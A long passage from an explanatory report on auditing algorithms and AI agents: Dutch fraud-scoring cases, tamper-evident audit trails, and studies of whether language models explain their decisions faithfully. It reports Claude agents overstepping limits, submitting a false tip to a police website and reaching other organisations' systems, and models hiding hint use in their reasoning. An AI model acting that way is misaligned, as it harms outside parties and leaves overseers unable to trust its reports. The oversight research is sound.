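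More recent comparisons support Rudin on average but leave room for exceptions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven types of model built from such curves with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, showed that TabPFN, a large neural network, clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 records. Amsterdam's 3,400 cases fall within that range, but TabPFN's reasons can't be read from a set of curves. Few people expect simple curve-based models to compete on images and text.

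The Dutch cases do not test the claim directly, since neither audit tried both kinds of model on the same people. Rotterdam does show that a city can accept all the drawbacks of a complex model and still get very little accuracy. An independent committee advising on Rotterdam's system concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) that a city must be able to explain its selection at every stage, and that Rotterdam's method was too complex for this. The committee would allow profiling under strict conditions, alongside random checks. It rejected inputs such as sex, postcode, number of children and visits to a psychologist, but accepted missed appointments and age.

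The committee approved the use of age, which shows the limits of judging a model by its inputs. Age may be a defensible criterion in principle, but the training data for Rotterdam's model included only 52 cases involving young people. The committee criticised the unrepresentative data, but as a separate matter.

Because Amsterdam's Smart Check model was readable, the welfare recipients' council could discuss its inputs one by one, and journalists could follow how it would score an invented applicant. But reading the model did not reveal its bias. Doctors could see the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model because asthma was an input, whereas Smart Check had no curve for nationality or sex because the city had deliberately left them out. The city found the bias by counting whom the model had wrongly flagged, which it could also have done with a black box.

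Simpler systems have failed in similar ways. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a rule-based profile that the national student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks. The profile was far simpler than either city's model, but it still contributed to indirect discrimination. For two decades, more than 100 Dutch municipalities also used a spreadsheet that counted factors such as driving a taxi or living in a poor neighbourhood, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Rudin's three-line rule is also openly harsher on young men. Readers can see this at once and object, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is acceptable.

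### What auditors can find with each kind of access

Companies and public bodies often prefer to let auditors query a model without showing them how it works. Rotterdam's case suggests that queries can reveal a lot. Comparing copies of profiles that differed only in sex required a way to submit them and read their scores, but no knowledge of the model's 500 trees.

How much an auditor can learn by querying a model depends on the model's structure. If she knows that it is a sum of 15 curves, she can recover each curve by varying one input and holding the rest fixed. With 20 test values per input, that takes about 300 queries. If the model also has terms for pairs of inputs, 42,000 queries would cover all 105 possible pairs. No such shortcut exists for a model like Rotterdam's, in which any input may change the effect of any other. Even if each of its 315 inputs had only two possible values,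 there would be about 10⁹⁵ combinations to test. The journalists therefore built their profiles from traits that already looked important, and may have missed other combinations.

Queries also cannot show whether a score was right, because an auditor needs to know what happened to people afterwards. The Rotterdam journalists had the model but lacked this information. The news organisation ProPublica had it for COMPAS and, without access to the model, found that among people who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

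| What the auditor has | What she can find out | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and later outcomes | Whether errors fall more heavily on one group | Which inputs cause this |
| Unlimited queries | How a change in one trait changes a score | Whether the score is right, and why the model learned it |
| The code | How the system prepares its inputs, and which checks the operator wrote | Anyone's score, without the fitted model |
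| The training data | Which groups are missing or badly sampled | How the model treats them, without the fitted model |

In Amsterdam's audit, the city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back only totals for each group. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this was the first of its kind. The arrangement protected applicants' privacy and gave the journalists the kind of error rates that Rotterdam had withheld.

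The journalists had to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign of manipulation. Although the model was readable, Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own results without a complete record of how it had built and tested the model. The city could no longer tell which past cases it had used for training and which for testing, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

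Auditors often lack data on ethnicity or nationality as well. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* proposes a method that doesn't need this data. It searches for groups of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently from everyone else. Someone then has to work out who is in these groups and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

Members of the public usually have none of this access. The Netherlands' national Algorithm Register gives them some information, but the public bodies that use the systems write the descriptions themselves. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) still filed information requests with ten municipalities to get their impact assessments and bias analyses.

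Smart Check also has an entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of the Dutch for "investigation-worthiness". It lists the kinds of data the model used and the human checks that followed a flag, and marks the system as out of use since September 2023. But two years after the pilot ended, the entry still stated that the model treated nearly all groups more equally than caseworkers did and was better at identifying which applications to investigate. It did not give the pilot's results, so anyone relying on it would think that Amsterdam had given up a fair and effective system for no apparent reason.

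## Audit trails for AI agents

AI agents need even fuller records than the ones Amsterdam needed, but didn't have, for Smart Check. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, for example by searching a database, filling in a form or sending an email. Smart Check produced one score per application, but an agent may take thousands of steps. An auditor who asks why the agent sent an email has to reconstruct the steps that led to it.

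*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for audit trails. In one hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and emails.

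### What to record, and who acted

The proposed audit trail starts with the company that trains the underlying model, before the bank is involved, and continues for as long as the chatbot is in use.

| Stage | Technical records | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, test results | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular data, release |
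| Choosing a model | Name, version, supplier, limits on use | Who started the project, who is responsible for the model in use |
| Adapting and testing it | Dataset version, training run, prompts, test results | Who judged it ready, for what use and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Version in use, settings, connected tools, safety filters | Decision to go live, limits of any pilot, who can reverse it |
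| Operation | When and how much people use it, triggered filters, signs of declining performance | Who handled an incident, what evidence they consulted, what they decided |

Every record has a time, an event type, an "actor", and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Software writes the technical records automatically. People enter the decisions, each of which is an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or an attestation, such as a statement that the bank has a licence for its data. They also record each decision's owner, reasons, scope and any conditions. The bank could therefore list everything that happened to the chatbot around the date of the complaint and see who had allowed it to go live.

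The trail shows the order of events but not their causes. Ojewale and colleagues accept that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice. They wrote a small program to demonstrate the format and left for future research how auditors and regulators would use such a trail.

### Recording what an agent does

A trail of this kind could show that the bank approved version 7 of an agent on Monday, but not which customers the agent emailed on Tuesday. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Auditable Agents*, noting that the format records events in a model's life, such as the start of training, but has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries or requests to other agents. An organisation could add these types without changing the rest of the design, but it would first have to decide what they should contain.

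Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper names five properties that the agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

- Action recoverability: the records contain each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry stating that the agent queried a database is not enough without the query and the result.
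- Lifecycle coverage: they include the retries, approvals and handovers around an action. Otherwise the auditor might not learn that a check had stopped an earlier draft and that a person had approved the next one.
- Policy checkability: they contain the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: they link the action to everyone and everything that led to it, from the user through any other agents to the tool that sent the email.
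- Evidence integrity: the auditor can tell whether anyone has changed the records since.

For policy checkability, the paper allows three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the records are insufficient to tell. If a rule requires a person to approve every email containing customer data, and the log has no field for approvals, the verdict is always the third, even if the log has millions of entries.

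Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works, including safety tests, monitoring tools and audit frameworks. None covered all five properties, and only two, including the design by Ojewale and colleagues, protected their records against tampering. Nian and colleagues scored the works themselves, and several of the works had other aims, so the comparison shows a gap in the research more than a failure of each work. They also cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. The scan is weaker evidence about audit trails, because a program can have unsafe tools and still keep good logs. The paper treats it only as an indirect sign.

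*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a record for each action an agent takes. Suppose the lender in the loan example uses an agent to send refusal letters. For each letter, the record would contain the action the agent proposed, the rules it was checked against, the officer who approved it, the command that ran, the result, the documents the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that had requested the letter.

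The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because it differs between suppliers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary information, and the supplier may forbid customers to log it. These reasons apply whether or not the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

### How hashes link the records

Ojewale and colleagues protect the trail with a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same string is meant to be infeasible. The hash of each record also depends on the record before it:

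h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) + record(i))

- record(i) is the text of the i-th record.
- h(i−1) is the hash of the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.
- The plus sign means that the program joins the two texts before it hashes them.

Suppose the lender's agent leaves three records. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

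| | Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.14: agent reads debts of 12,000 in the credit file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9.15: no officer reviews the refusal | 41b9 | e306 |
| 3 | 9.16: agent sends the refusal | 90d2 | 5a7f |

After the applicant complains, an employee changes record 2 to "officer approves the refusal". The auditor's program starts at "GENESIS" and recomputes every hash. For record 1 it gets 7c1e, which matches the file. For record 2 it gets e306, but the file contains 41b9, so the program reports record 2 as the first mismatch.

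The employee could also replace 41b9 with e306 in the file. Record 3 would then fail the check, because the lender computed its hash, 90d2, from 41b9, and recalculating it from e306 gives 5a7f. To hide the change, the employee would also have to replace the hash of every later record.

### What a valid chain can hide

Anyone who can write to the whole file can easily replace every later hash. SHA-256 is public, the starting word is fixed, and a laptop can recompute millions of records in minutes. The employee could even write a new history from "GENESIS" onwards, and an auditor who saw only this version would find nothing wrong.

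Deleting records from the end of the chain takes even less work. If the employee deletes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain. Recomputing the hashes therefore can't show that the last records are missing unless the auditor knows from another source how the trail should end, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail.

A valid chain also does not show that its records were true when the lender wrote them. If the applicant owed 8,000 but the lender recorded 12,000, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. The agent could have sent another letter through a mail program that the recorder does not monitor, and the chain would show no gap because it links only the records added to it.

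### Anchoring the chain outside

Signing each record with a secret key prevents employees who don't have the key from forging records, but the lender has the key and can still sign a new history.

The remedy is to periodically deposit a hash somewhere the lender cannot change it. If an outside service received 90d2 at 9.17 on 3 March, any rewritten version of the three records would end in a hash other than 90d2. The method resembles the commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed for secret formulas.

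Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls. Sending every hash there would be expensive, so their program collects, for example, 100 records. It hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, M, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The program then links the batches to each other in the same way as single records:

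R(t) = SHA-256(M(t) + R(t−1))

Here t is the batch number, and only R(t) and a reference to the previous batch go on the blockchain. To prove that one letter was in the batch, the lender discloses that letter's record and the seven other hashes that lead from it to M, and can keep the other 99 records private.

Until a batch is on the blockchain, someone who controls the lender's computer can rewrite it. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 records, assuming one action a second.

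| Records per batch | Time before anchoring | Cost on a cheaper secondary network | Cost on the main Ethereum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten places. The simple chain exposed every swap of two records, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and deletion of the last record. It also missed every "fork", in which an operator keeps two valid histories and shows each to different people. With anchoring, the system detected everything. These results follow mostly from the mathematics, so the test shows that the program works, but not how well it would withstand a resourceful attacker.

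A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. Two companies that agree on an auditor in advance can use a timestamping service. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust, which is roughly the position of a refused loan applicant and her lender. But she would also need the lender to keep the record and show it to her, because she could not recover its contents from the hash alone.

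### Recording from outside the agent

Anchoring cannot recover an action that nobody recorded. To ensure that every action is recorded, the operator has to send them all through a gateway that the agent does not control. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis. When the model chooses an action, Aegis checks it against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. In every case, it writes a signed and chained record.

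In tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action, mostly to check it. The flight recorder's median of 48 microseconds covers only recording, so the two figures are not comparable. Both are far shorter than the one to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. The flight recorder uses 512 bytes per record, so an agent that acts once a second would produce about 44 megabytes a day, which costs almost nothing to store. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless actions, and someone has to deal with each false alarm.

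An operator can still bypass its own gateway or switch it off. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They have not built this, and they note that flaws in the hardware would leave some risk.

If all the logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote which text. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly alters each agent's choice of words in a pattern tied to a secret key. With four to six agents working together, an auditor who had the key could attribute 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. The operator has to set up the method beforehand, and it cannot show whether an agent followed a rule.

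### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit agent has to work out for itself which events the article covers.

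Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Six months may be too short for the loan applicant. If the lender refuses her on 3 March and she goes to court in the autumn, the minimum period will have ended in early September. Banks, however, must keep the logs with the documents required by financial services law, which they may have to keep for longer.

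None of the three articles requires hash chains. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 prescribes no cryptographic protection, so a lender could comply with an ordinary log that its own staff can edit. European technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027 partly because these standards were late. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also has a draft format for agent logs with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures, but such drafts are working documents with no formal status.

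### The privacy objection

A complete trail can do harm. The credit agent's log would contain whatever the agent had read about each applicant, and would show which officer approved what and when. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers or users. A hash chain seems to make the problem worse, because deleting one person's record breaks every later link.

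The usual answer is for the operator to put only a hash of each record in the chain, with a few details such as the time and the tool, and to encrypt the content and store it elsewhere. The operator can later delete the content without breaking any links. In the flight recorder, every record has its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those records.

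This protection has limits. The program derives the individual keys from a batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can open the whole batch. Someone who can guess most of a record can also test the guesses against its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying the keys would satisfy the GDPR's rules on erasure depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

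Deletion can also deprive the person it protects of evidence, as in the Poste Italiane case. Logging details about a message instead of its text, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend, creates a similar problem, because an auditor may be unable to tell whether an email disclosed private information. Operators can limit the conflict between privacy and auditing by deciding in advance which rules an auditor will need to check and keeping only the fields those checks require.

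### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review that depended on the company's own records of what agents had done. It describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies, in ways Anthropic had not intended. One of the review's four categories covers sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it should not have. Anthropic called the effects minimal and notified each government agency involved.

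An AI model submitted a form to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about a murder listed on the site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic could state that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, that it submitted the form on 18 July, and that its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

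The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's records could show what the model had sent, but the police needed the website's records to learn what happened to it. The website's entry also independently confirmed Anthropic's account, which is better evidence than a hash chain kept by one party.

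Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the notification. The public dates do not show how many of those days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how many between noticing it and telling the police. The spam label explains why the police did not raise the alarm. Anthropic found the October cases in a review, begun in July, of its models' past activity, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Even a record protected by a hash chain cannot give a prompt warning if nobody examines it until a later review.

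### Too many records to read

The large number of records probably contributed to the delay. In an earlier review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic looked for security tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake and gained access to other organisations' systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and found three incidents.

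Anthropic had used an automated search to choose those transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed some. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident from January, which had been on record for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Someone reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to finish. Critics could fairly object that a record too large for a person to read doesn't really work as an audit trail.

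Software can do most of the reading. Anthropic's first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of those it scanned. Claude reviewed these, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, and a Claude model may overlook the same things in a transcript as the Claude model that produced it.

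Better records also make searching easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had assessed the harmful action. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. With a separate field for safety checks, the search returned only that entry. The researchers had planted the failure and written the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident should expect less precise results.

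Records with separate fields also let a program check rules as the agent works. If a log has fields for the website, the type of action and any human approval, the program can raise an alarm within seconds when an agent submits a form to a police website without approval. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the time from a violation to its discovery, which they call audit detection latency. In the Philadelphia case, this latency was at most 81 days.

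But someone has to think of the rule first, and it is hard to list sensitive websites for an agent that visits random ones. A rule that flagged every form submission would catch more, but staff would have to check many harmless ones. Сизов reports that Anthropic took the blunter measure of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

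## Language models asked to explain their own decisions

An audit trail does not have to include an agent's reasons, but a lender that uses a language model can ask the model why it refused someone. It will get a fluent answer within seconds, without computing Shapley values or running a search algorithm.

A language model generates an explanation of its own decision in the same way as any other text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that it has no record to consult of how it reached the decision. They think that models are much better at giving plausible explanations than faithful ones. In the mortgage experiment, for example, a model cited a credit history it had not been given.

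### Counterfactuals on request

Counterfactuals make this testable, because anyone who can run the model can check whether the change would have worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which have newer successors. There were three tasks:

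- Income: predict from age and education whether someone in the US earns more than $50,000.
- House prices: predict from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house costs more than $1.5 million.
- Heart disease: predict from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient has it.

Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, few enough for the researchers to collect a model's prediction for every one. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its prediction would be the opposite, and looked up its earlier prediction for the revised case. The test measured only how well the model could anticipate its own predictions, so it did not matter whether those predictions were right about real people or houses.

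A counterfactual was valid if it changed the prediction. For valid ones, the researchers measured the excess distance, which is how much further the model had moved the case than necessary. They divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results, so a distance of 1 means that every feature changed by its full range.

One version of the request asked only for a revised case, and the other asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it. The table gives the range across the seven models.

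| Task | Validity, simple request | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89–100% | 0.06–0.16 | 10–67% | 0.01–0.03 |
| House prices | 78–100% | 0.30–0.42 | 10–40% | 0.01–0.07 |
| Heart disease | 91–100% | 0.19–0.50 | 19–34% | 0.01–0.07 |

With the simple request, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but they altered the inputs much more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 answered in 46% of cases with the largest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the counterfactuals changed too little to alter the prediction. The models found the smallest change that would alter it in only 3% of cases with the simple request and 15% with the stricter one.

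Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same decisions. The applicant, who earns 30,000, asks what would have got her the loan. The answer "Earn 100,000" is valid, since she would score 168, but useless because 36,000 would have been enough. If incomes in the table run from 0 to 100,000 and the smallest sufficient change is 6,000 more income, the excess distance is (70 − 6) / 100 / 3, or 0.21. The answer "Earn 1,000 more" is false, though it sounds far more helpful, because she would score 30 and the model would refuse her again.

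The false answer is probably more harmful, because she can see that 100,000 is extravagant, but nothing about 31,000 would make her suspicious.

### Why the models missed

Decisions too unstable to have a clear boundary do not fully explain the models' failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions varied only near the boundary, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings. Poor arithmetic does not fully explain the failures either. When o3 had to pick the nearest of four houses by the same distance measure, it was right in all 1,000 trials.

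The missing step seems to be self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek model wrote while looking for counterfactuals. The model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned as if another model had made the decision and did not predict its own answer for the revised house. Instructing it to do so raised its validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to learn self-prediction, because it never rewards the model for correctly predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

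Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that worked. The researchers measured how much of the original text survived, but they could not tell whether a much smaller edit would also have worked, because nobody can list every possible film review.

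They also found that a prompt can make an explanation look better while making it less accurate. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but changed the models' predictions less often. A lender that chose its prompt by showing explanations to its staff could easily pick the one that produces less accurate explanations.

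### Written reasoning and the hint test

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text does not necessarily explain the model's decision, but *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers in the sample, 16 of 42 did so.

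Whether this text is faithful is hard to test, because nobody can observe everything that shaped the answer. Researchers therefore plant one factor themselves:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
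4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

For the lender, the hint might be a colleague's note in the file, such as "I'd turn this one down". If the note changes the decision but the reasoning covers only income and debt, the reasoning is unfaithful.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time in their test, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it relied on them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

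Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

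These percentages are uncertain, partly because they depend on how faithfulness was measured. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and accepted any match. For the professor hint, the first method gave 54% and the second 97%. Some models may mention the professor and then present the answer as their own conclusion, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that is faithful. A model that switched to the hinted answer by chance would also count as influenced, which would make its reasoning seem less faithful than it was.

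Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which may be all that a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt had told the models to select one option, so short answers without reasons were to be expected, though Young thinks the models suppress the information. Either way, a loan applicant who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the colleague's note, but an auditor could find it if the lender had kept the reasoning.

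The hint test is also becoming less useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that it relies on a weakness that disappears as models improve, since the test cannot show whether a model is honest if the model ignores the hint. They note that Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the written reasoning was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior", which is encouraging, although it is the developer's summary of its own model.

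Another kind of test removes single steps from the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step can still be accurate. For example, a model that can classify a film review as positive without written reasoning may still explain the classification correctly, and deleting a sentence from that explanation would not change the answer.

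### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

The evaluation organisation METR concludes from this that if a model needs to write something down to work it out, the text has to contain the working. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and examines whether a reviewer can learn what she needs from it.

METR changed the hint test to use maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so the model could not succeed by guessing. The hints ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out the steps. METR accepted the model's reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the hint or showed every major step in working it out.

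Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, only three were plausibly unfaithful. Another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases, and did almost as well with easy clues that the solver often failed to mention. Reasoning that omits the real cause can therefore still reveal it, for example by reaching a difficult answer without any calculation.

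The test may make the models look somewhat better than they are. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues, and acknowledges that this prompt may also have led them to mention the clues more. The detector also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the honest cases. If a lender made 10,000 decisions and a forbidden factor affected 100 of them, the detector would catch 99 but would also flag about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

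METR's strongest result also does not carry over to a simple loan decision. A model can weigh three numbers without writing anything down, and a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity could influence it without appearing in the written reasoning either. Written reasoning is better evidence about an agent that has to plan many steps, such as the agents in the previous section. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can track whether such reasoning remains useful. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult tasks, but the ratings do not show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

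### Changing the input and running the model again

An auditor can check an explanation without trusting the model's account of itself. Suppose the model writes that it refused the loan applicant because of her debts:

1. The auditor obtains the exact input, instructions, settings and model version behind the refusal.
2. She works out what the explanation implies. If debt was decisive, lower debts should lead to approval, and a different name should make no difference.
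3. She makes one of these changes and runs the model in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answer and try to be consistent with it.
4. She repeats both the original and the changed version many times and compares how often the model refuses.

The auditor can also correct a counterfactual that overstates the change needed. If the explanation gives the required income as 100,000, she can try 65,000, halfway between that and the applicant's real income, and keep halving the gap. After six runs she would reach 36,000, as long as the model's decisions are consistent and a higher income never counts against anyone. A short program could do this before the lender sends the explanation, so there is little excuse for sending an untested one.

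In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues used reruns to test ordinary explanations in prose. They took 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from tables about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other models had to predict how the tested model would decide the second case in each pair, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is

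(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removes. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. This is consistent with the failures of 2025, because an explanation can identify the right factor but not the threshold.

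Most of that information did not depend on the model explaining itself. Substituting an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer lowered the scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Apparently, any sensible account of why someone might give that answer provides much of the benefit.

In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation was misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes and reran the case, it swerved and killed the men again, an inconsistency that the first answer alone would not have revealed. This example is not typical. In the income task, misleading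 explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race.

Randomness makes such checks harder. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same file can produce different decisions. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 when her debts are 4,000 lower. Debt clearly matters, but an auditor who ran each version once would see a refusal followed by an approval only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Running the original file twice would produce the same pattern 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). From the repeated runs, the applicant could also learn that she might have got the loan on another try, which no counterfactual could show her.

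Randomness in a model's answers also limits how high any explanation can score. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the model's most likely answer would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Some settings reduce the randomness in a model's output, but small differences in wording can still change it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough. They also warn that a model may keep giving the same answer after a tester deletes the relevant words, because it falls back on what it learned in training. An auditor therefore needs a comparison group of irrelevant edits, such as a reordered list or a different date format. If these change the decision as often as lowering the debt does, she has learned little about how debt affects the decision.

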